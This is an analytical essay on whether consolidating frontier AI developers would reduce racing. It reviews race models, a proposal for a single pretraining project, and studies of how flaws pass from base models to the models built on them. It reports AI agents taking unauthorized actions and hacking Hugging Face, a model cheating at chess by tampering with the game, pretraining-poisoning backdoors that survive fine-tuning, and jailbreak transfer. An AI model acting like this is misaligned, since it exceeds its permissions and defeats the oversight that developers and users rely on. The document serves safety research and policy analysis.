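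The second term comes from the commercial prize for the company that ends up as market leader. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and κ measures by how much. Gan's value is 0.075, which means a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize's share of the industry's total future value is π, and surviving companies keep the rest whether or not they win. Each company competes with N − 1 rivals for the prize. When all are level, a month's head start is worth κ(N − 1)π/N to each company, and multiplying by N as before gives κ(N − 1)π.

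With three developers π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent for the prize, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The hurdle is measured against the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. A total of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing developer would accept another month of delay only if it lowered that total by at least 0.083.

Adding developers raises both terms. The prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but the number of rivals grows faster than π shrinks.

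| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that three developers race at the speed in that scenario. The middle row is therefore an input, and the model's results are the changes from it in the rows on either side. Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and repeats some of the calculations with 25 per cent, which lowers the hurdle for three developers to 1.7 per cent a month. Below about 12 per cent the method stops working, because companies would race faster than the scenario assumes even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers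 report medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

That makes the levels in the table unreliable as forecasts. The direction of the effect is better supported, since Gan proves that the hurdle rises with the number of developers whatever the other values are. A higher hurdle means a faster race as long as delay is worth more to a company going fast than to one going slowly, which is true in the baseline but not in every variant.

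Another weakness of the last row is that a developer spending 95 per cent of its computing power on capability and 5 per cent on safety has none left to serve customers. Gan leaves income from customers out of the calculation, but a real company needs it to pay for its chips, so four real developers would probably spend well under 95 per cent of their computing power on capability.

In this version, the third developer adds 22 percentage points of risk, the fourth adds 6, and the fifth adds nothing because the other four are already at the maximum. This result partly reflects how Gan counts danger, which weakens it as an argument for keeping a fifth developer. Gan gives each of N developers a 1/N share of the danger, so a new developer makes the others' work count for less and adds danger only if it makes everyone hurry.

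Gan also tries a version in which each developer carries a fixed amount of danger. A company's share of the harm no longer shrinks as others join, and a month's lead improves its chance of winning less when it has many rivals. The hurdle is highest with three developers and falls to about 8.0 per cent with four, so each may slow down a little. But if four developers raced as hard as three, the total danger would rise by a third and the chance of catastrophe would go from 75 to 84 per cent. Slowing down offsets only part of this increase, and Gan finds that the overall risk rises with each additional developer from one to five.

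### What the models assume and what they omit

The three models differ in what a new developer brings to the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it brings no resources of its own and draws on a common pool. In Gan's model, it arrives with as much computing power as each of the others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it brings another chance of an unusually capable team, which is why adding a developer can occasionally make the race safer.

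Racing also differs between the models. Gan's developers can't cut safety research and can go faster only by making their customers worse off, whereas developers in the other two models give up safety directly. The answer is more credible because such different models mostly lead to it, but it would be more credible still if they didn't share so many omissions.

The models' largest omission is any benefit from diversity. No developer in them finds a flaw in another's AI, defends anyone against it, or discovers a safety method that others copy. On Gan's figures, three developers would be as safe as two only if the third removed slightly under half of the total danger through checking, defence or shared discoveries, and four would be as safe as three only if the fourth removed about 18 per cent. Removing nearly half seems a lot to ask of one company, but removing 18 per cent might be possible,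 at least if the fourth developer's models really differed from the others'.

A related model, in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition*, does account for similarity between developers. They study when companies release a risky technology, and find that a race to release too early is more likely when the companies' technologies are more alike. Presumably a company whose approach differs from its rival's has less to lose by waiting, since it still has a chance if the rival's product fails. They also find that competition can make companies release too late, as they wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. If they are right, a fifth developer that copied the leaders might intensify the race more than one with its own methods.

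The models also leave out the dangers of having too few developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, a company that kept full control of its AI and used it to seize a country would count as a success.

Cutting the number of developers to two does not end the race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can exceed what anyone knows how to make safe. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are only slightly past the safe point, but race if they are well beyond it. Under some conditions, racing forever is the only stable outcome. Anyone who uses these models to argue for two developers instead of five can expect a slower race, but would still need a way to stop it.

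### One country's merger, another country's race

Governments can merge or close companies only in their own countries. If the five American developers arguably at the frontier merged into one, the world would still have at least two developers, an American project and a Chinese one.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, reducing the number of developers could backfire if those remaining were more hostile to one another. When teams don't know one another's capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Going from six teams to two would therefore leave the risk unchanged if enmity tripled, and increase it if enmity rose further. American companies mostly compete for customers and prestige, whereas two national projects would compete for military power, and each government might well regard the other's success as nearly as bad as a disaster.

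Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, consider the same problem in terms of the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. Merging the American projects would pool their computing power, which should lengthen the lead, so a faster American project could in theory reduce racing later.

Several things might prevent this. China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and some racing could continue between its teams. China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even if they had time to. Hadshar and Davidson expect the race with China to intensify, but accept that they could be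 wrong, particularly if China can't get enough computing power to compete or the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Supporters argue that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask how a rival with nuclear weapons would react. If superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to stop the project with cyberattacks or even bombs.

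Better security can stop a rival from stealing the project's work and erasing its lead, but a rival that can't keep up by stealing may see an attack as its only option. Tight security probably also means bringing people and equipment together in fewer places, which makes the project easier to destroy.

The rival might leave the project alone for one of three reasons. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not know how far the project had got, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it could win, but then it must be close behind, which leaves no time for caution.

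Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous to whoever builds it that each country would prefer to hold back, provided it trusted the other to do the same. A race is therefore avoidable in their model, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even if the other holds back. In their example, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

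If they are right about this, much depends on what each country believes about the other, and a single national project is about the clearest sign that a country intends to race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would have sent that signal openly. A country that feared losing might then race even if it believed that superintelligence was quite likely to escape control. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

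This reasoning depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly enough to upset the military balance. If its effects are gradual, other countries have time to adapt and less reason to attack or panic. The reasoning also applies much more to state projects than to ordinary business decisions. China has little reason to see a military threat in the sale of a struggling American developer to a competitor, or in a government's refusal to rescue one. The danger of provoking a rival country is therefore a strong argument against merging all developers into one national project, but a very weak one against letting six developers become three.

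## The case for seeking diversity downstream of a few base models

If six frontier developers became three, the other three could stay in business by giving up pretraining and building on the remaining developers' base models, which costs far less. People who hold this third view expect this arrangement to preserve most of the useful variety and remove most of the racing. In the example of the struggling fourth or fifth company, they would want the government to refuse to fund another pretraining run, and perhaps to help the company adapt another developer's model.

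Whether they are right depends on downstream diversity, meaning the differences that developers can introduce after pretraining.

### A project that only pretrains

The most specific version of this idea came from a participant in the online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper, who proposed a single "Pre-Training Project" to pretrain the West's frontier models and assess them for catastrophic risks. The project would be limited to those two jobs and the further training they require, such as turning a model into an agent that helps with the project's own research, or checking whether a method of adapting the model is safe.

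More than five private companies would do all the later work. They would fine-tune the base model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), connect it to tools, turn it into products, sell access and assess the safety of each use. For example, the project might test whether the base model can help someone make a weapon, while a company selling a medical assistant would test for bad medical advice.

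Racing within the West would probably stop, because only the project would be allowed to increase the effective computing power used for pretraining, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A company that wanted a better base model would have to wait for the project's next one, as would its competitors. The project could therefore spend another six months on safety tests without any Western rival overtaking it, though a race with China could continue.

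The companies could still race in the training they do themselves, though. Developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and mostly happens after pretraining. Five companies with the same base model would compete largely on this training, and might skimp on safety to do more of it. To stop that, the rule would probably have to cap the computing power for all training, which would also limit how different the companies' models could become.

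The proposal relies on bans and close monitoring to keep the project within its limits. Without products of its own, the project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or steer the technology's uses towards its own benefit. It also couldn't use huge profits and superhuman AI to lobby and shape public opinion. The participant admitted that finding out whether such limits could hold would take more work.

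The research agents look like the largest gap. The project would have the most capable AI before anyone else, and an agent that can do AI research can presumably also write propaganda or look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The companies would have no other supplier, so someone would also have to regulate the price of the base model.

Giving companies enough access is also difficult, because changing a base model deeply requires training its parameters. If the project hands the parameters over, thieves have at least five more places to steal them from. If the companies have to work on the project's computers, the project can watch and interrupt everything they build.

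### Ways to make one base model behave differently

Developers can add variety at several depths.

| Source of variety | What it changes | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | The instructions, information and software that a model works with | All of the model's parameters |
| Fine-tuning on different data and objectives | The parameters, usually by small amounts, and the behaviour that training rewards | Most of the knowledge and habits from pretraining |
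| Separately trained monitors | What the second model looks for and how readily it raises an alarm | The base model, unless the monitor has its own |
| Narrow or older systems | Usually the pretraining itself | Often some of the data and methods |
| Different evaluators and deployers | Who tests the model, under what conditions and with what incentives | The model |

Changing the prompt is probably the easiest way to get variety, and probably the weakest. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts and had AI models look for them. Asking a model to review its own work in a fresh session, instead of in the conversation that produced it, barely helped. Two fresh reviews by that model together caught 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of the two with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7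 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

Tools can add more independence than prompts, because some don't rely on a model's judgement. A program that runs code and reports whether it crashes gives the same result whichever model calls it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, instead of models alone. Their experiments cover only models without tools, so they don't show how much independence tools add.

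A monitor is a model that watches another one. It can be useful even if the two have much in common, as long as they err in different directions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the existing judge. The arrangement that improved most on the judge, by 10 points, used a larger and a smaller model from the same family. One tended not to commit to a verdict, while the other decided readily. This is encouraging for the third view, but the experiment covered only six arrangements. Models of different sizes also normally need separate pretraining runs, so the result shows that a second model family may be unnecessary but leaves open whether a second base model is needed.

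Narrow and older systems have a simpler advantage as checkers. A model from 2025 can't have a flaw that entered the training data in 2026. But weak checkers miss a lot, and in Song's experiment the cheapest outside reviewer did no better than the original model reviewing its work a second time. If one project did all the pretraining, the older models available in a few years would also come from that project.

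Having many evaluators and deployers increases the chance that someone notices a flaw in the shared model. But the flaw can still do damage in everyone's products until the project repairs the base model or the companies work around it.

### What variants inherit from their base

The main objection to the third view is that the worst flaws may arise during pretraining and persist whatever the companies do afterwards. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this.

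Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data, with three base models for each, and safety-trained every base model in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreaks 20 times on every model and measured how closely any two models matched in which jailbreaks worked on them.

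| What the two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Chance that a jailbreak reliable on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliable" here means that the jailbreak worked at least nine times in ten. The best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for its sibling in 67 per cent of cases, but it was the best for a model from another training run on the same data in only 27 per cent.

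This is strong evidence that a shared base model matters, but real products would be less alike than these siblings. The siblings differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples, and companies trying to build different products would change far more. The models also had only a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did vary the fine-tuning data. They trained every combination of two base models and two sets of instruction data three times, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same choice is reworded. Models with different bases were about 12 per cent further apart in their patterns of bias than models with the same base. Different fine-tuning data increased the distance by about 4 per cent. The base again mattered more, and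 they found the same pattern in models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. But both differences are small compared with the variation among models in general, so models that share a base are still far from identical.

A lightly adapted model can inherit much more from its base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a language model closely related to the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Song puts the figure at about 60 per cent for pairs of models in general on that leaderboard.

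Wrong answers and jailbreaks are only a rough guide to misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured it more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. An ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. When extra documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1 per cent of the pretraining data, the rate was 9 per cent. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent, so most of the difference from pretraining remained.

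In the same experiment, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, at 51 per cent, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with clearer examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. So companies working from a flawed base model might correct some of its flaws, though it is hard to know in advance which ones. But *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) had already found that a little further training in the wrong direction can quickly return a model to its behaviour from pretraining.

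Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training. This suggests that the project could release an unfinished base model and let each company complete the pretraining with its own data. The companies' models might then differ in ways that ordinary fine-tuning can't produce, at perhaps a tenth of the cost of training a base model from scratch.

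Testers could easily misjudge such variants. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers took a partly trained model and made six versions that differed only in roughly the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After a first round of fine-tuning, the versions looked alike in their refusals and abilities, but they diverged when given the same further training.

### Hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning

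A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model meets a particular trigger. It's a useful test for the third view because a misaligned model might act similarly, behaving well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by replacing 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining text with documents that linked a trigger to a harmful command. They then trained the model to act as an agent in three stages, using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The rate had been 92.0 per cent after the first stage, so the later stages did nothing to remove the backdoor. Without the trigger, the model almost never issued the command, and it scored as well as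 a clean model on tests of ability.

The result depended heavily on the trigger, and with a different trigger the success rate was only 10.5 per cent. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Nobody knows whether this trend continues up to frontier scale. If it does, the companies downstream of a Pre-Training Project would inherit the backdoor and have little reason to suspect it.

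Some fine-tuning is more effective. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), training a compromised model on an unrelated task cut a backdoor's success rate to about 40 per cent. But fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who hid behaviour in a base model that appeared only after a user fine-tuned the model on harmless data. A safety assessment of the base model alone could miss this behaviour. To detect it, the project would have to fine-tune its own model in many of the ways the companies might and test the results, which the proposal allows.

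### Flaws that pass between variants

Companies with the same base model could also pass flaws to one another through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They made a model favour an animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model began to favour owls as well. This happened only when the two models came from the same base. They suggest that when two models start with the same parameters, training the second to imitate the first's outputs also makes it more like the first in other respects.

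More worrying traits can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A second model with the same base, trained only on number sequences from the first, answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. They also got a model to cheat at chess by having it tamper with the game. Models trained on its number sequences tried to do the same in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent before that training.

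A different base usually gives good protection, though later experiments disagree about how complete it is.

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under instructions to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers about animals, and a Llama student in a few per cent.
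- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer under every condition they tested, including between models with different architectures. Among the small Pythia students that showed a clear effect, the typical shift was 35.3 percentage points with the same base, and 0.8 when both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed.

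Tang and colleagues also trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain much more information than finished text. With this method, a shared base gave no consistent advantage, so separate bases may offer little protection to companies that copy a model this way.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when they changed the prompt between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training a whole model, but that model was very small.

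Even a fragile effect would matter to the Pre-Training Project, because all the companies' models would share a base and each company could cheaply copy a competitor's skills by training on its outputs. One company's mistake could spread to the others' models through data that no filter would flag. The project could forbid companies to train on one another's outputs, but this would be hard to enforce once those outputs were all over the web.

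### One base model or two or three

A single base model also gives attackers a single target and leaves one organisation in control of what everyone else builds on. Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy critical AI systems from several suppliers would no longer help, because a secret loyalty in the shared base model could reach every supplier's models. The experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that a base model could carry a secret loyalty, since whoever controls pretraining can plant far more in the data than an outsider can.

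Many supporters of downstream diversity would presumably reply that "a few" need not mean one. The cheapest way for a single project to get two base models is to pretrain twice. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a second run on the same data accounted for most of the available difference, and also changing the data added little. Even repeating a run with the same random starting point on other hardware lowered the correlation between siblings from about 0.98 to 0.84. *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, found a similar pattern in commercial models. Two Qwen models shared 63.8 per cent of their failures, close to the 62.8 per cent shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different developers.

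Two training runs by one project would not create a race between Western developers, and each model could help check the other for accidental flaws. The second run would protect much less against deliberate flaws, because both models would have any secret loyalty the project's leaders wanted and any backdoor from poisoned text in their shared training data. Separate companies that trained on the same public web could also share such a backdoor, so protection against poisoning requires different data as well as different owners.

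With two or three owners, each supplying several downstream companies, a customer could switch base models or use one to monitor another. No owner could charge monopoly prices unless the owners colluded. The race would return, but it might be milder than today's. In Gan's model, about nine tenths of the pressure on two developers to hurry comes from the commercial prize for the market leader. If the owners could only pretrain, and had to sell their base models at a regulated price, that prize would be much smaller.

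Another participant in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper preferred computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's idea of a coalition that develops several AGIs together. Its members might start their training runs at the same time, each on its own computers. They could then have separate staff, data and methods without any member gaining by going first, but only while they all kept to the schedule.

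## Whether rivalry between developers weakens safety in practice

The models of the race assume that developers will give up safety for speed if that helps them win. By December 2026, the companies had left enough of a record to check this assumption. Some of the record fits it, but some fits the opposite idea, a race to the top, in which companies compete by being safer than one another and so raise everyone's standards. Changes in a company's standards are usually easy to see, but it is much harder to tell whether a competitor had anything to do with them.

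### What people inside the companies report

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so some of the people describing this pressure also decide how to respond to it.

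The statement is good evidence that competitive pressure exists, but weaker evidence about its effects. The signatories don't name a skipped test or a model released too early. Executives also have some interest in blaming competitors for a pace that they themselves profit from. The statement doesn't include any proposal to have fewer developers.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September gave a similar account and had less to gain from it. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

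In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, outside experts rated 24 risks over the five years from late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths. They estimated that pragmatic precautions by governments and companies would reduce that chance to 10 per cent or less, while the chance of catastrophe from centralised power would remain above 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions about the future, and the competitive dynamics category includes races between states.

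*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people want to keep such models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees and researchers told Axios they fear executives will choose profit over safety.

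That fear is about what executives will do, and so far the companies have held those models back. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But a company can still use an unreleased model to build its next one. The pressure to hurry is just as strong in that internal work, far fewer people are watching, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

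### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Several companies have made parts of their frameworks conditional on what their competitors do.

OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The Decoder noted that any adjustment must not increase the overall risk. Two months before OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

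In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its main justification was that if it slowed down while others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

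In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, if necessary, in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
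- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case of that kind. It will then match or exceed their precautions.

Neither promise applies when several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless, which is the case that most worries people who fear racing. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. This does not satisfy Zvi Mowshowitz, who complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that no mechanism prevents the release of an unsafe model.

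Both conditions are harder to meet with more developers. Suppose each rival has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are careful is 90 per cent with one rival and 59 per cent with five. One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, and the chance of having at least one is 10 per cent with one rival and 41 per cent with five. Companies respond to the same laws and accidents, so their behaviour probably isn't independent and the real difference is likely to be smaller. Still, this is one of the few places in the record where the number of rivals matters, rather than just whether a company has any.

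Anthropic's terms may soon matter in practice. Under them, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. OpenAI is so close behind on public tests that Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon meet the threshold too.

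Competition is a plausible reason for Anthropic's February revision. But Anthropic admits that the situation it describes, in which it pauses and careless developers overtake it, had not yet happened. The company had also found its thresholds hard to define, and a pause would have been expensive even without competitors. Rivalry probably contributed to the revision, but the only evidence of how much comes from Anthropic, which benefited from the change.

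### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a 2025 model, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster.

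A case from 2024 fits the first explanation better. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

Testing time is an imperfect measure, however. Developers now release models more often, so each one may differ less from the last, and a good automated test can do in a day what took people weeks. But a short deadline makes it hard for outside testers to look for anything they hadn't planned to.

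Rivalry did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from pausing some work over safety concerns in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI paused some work and slowed the release of its Astra model, a few days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

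Anthropic's pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, though it may look like a copy of OpenAI's. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons for pausing. Accidents explain both pauses better than competition does. Rivalry didn't prevent either company from slowing down, but it may have kept the pauses short. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressures.

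### Good practices that spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how a race to the top is supposed to work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that competition also causes a race to the bottom, and that a company does most to raise other companies' standards when it leads, which means speeding up the field.

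The spread of safety frameworks is the most common example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had originally proposed the idea.

But governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks. Britain asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. California and the European Union have since set their own requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit them. Imitation may account for the first two or three frameworks, but government pressure probably explains most of the later ones. More frameworks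 now also include clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals relax theirs.

Chinese developers have begun to change their safety practices too. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a published safety report. Tencent has since issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thorbecke mentions debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials are planning legislation. Again, it is hard to tell whether competition or the expectation of a law led to these changes.

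Companies have also let rivals and outsiders look for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, relaxed some safeguards to make this possible, and published what they found. Nothing like this could happen with only one developer. But the exercise reflected cooperation between competitors more than competition itself, and it covered only public models. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. An OpenAI co-founder said the two events were unrelated, but they show how easily commercial conflict could disrupt this kind of testing.

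Access for outside evaluators looks more like a race to the top. Amodei committed Anthropic to it in an essay in the autumn of 2026. Then, in October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The timing suggests that OpenAI was keeping up with Anthropic, but both companies also had accidents to explain and investors to reassure, and the White House accord encouraged the industry to take similar steps.

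Rivalry can also limit what evaluators tell the public. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI progress had accelerated. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unredacted figures, just below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Zinner reports that METR could not discuss Anthropic's forecasts for future models in a broader assessment, because Anthropic had redacted information that might "accelerate other AI developers". Such redaction is a reasonable precaution in a race, but a sole developer would not need it.

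### Why the record can't settle the question of numbers

One close rival seems to be enough to create pressure, but there is very little evidence on how much a fourth or fifth adds. Nobody has observed the same AI industry with two frontier developers and then with six. Nearly all the evidence from AI concerns a few leaders, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it might have looked the same if the other companies hadn't existed.

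Artificial Analysis' count of developers near the top rose from two to six in the summer of 2026. If each new rival makes companies less careful, caution should have declined afterwards, yet both leaders paused some training. The pauses don't show that the newcomers made them more careful either, because in the same few weeks OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the employees published their statement, and the models became more dangerous. With one industry and so many changes at once, nobody can isolate the effect of the number of developers.

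A better test would compare safety across many separate markets with different numbers of competitors, using a measure that the firms don't control. Economists have done this in other industries.

### Garages, rating agencies and hospitals

Private garages in New York State test cars' exhaust emissions, and the state limits what they can charge. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient even though this was illegal. New garages used leniency to attract business. In an earlier study of California, Thomas Hubbard found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed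 it.

Drivers can see how strict a garage's emissions testing is, but they don't want strict testing, because other people breathe most of the dirty air. Competition between garages therefore made the testing less strict.

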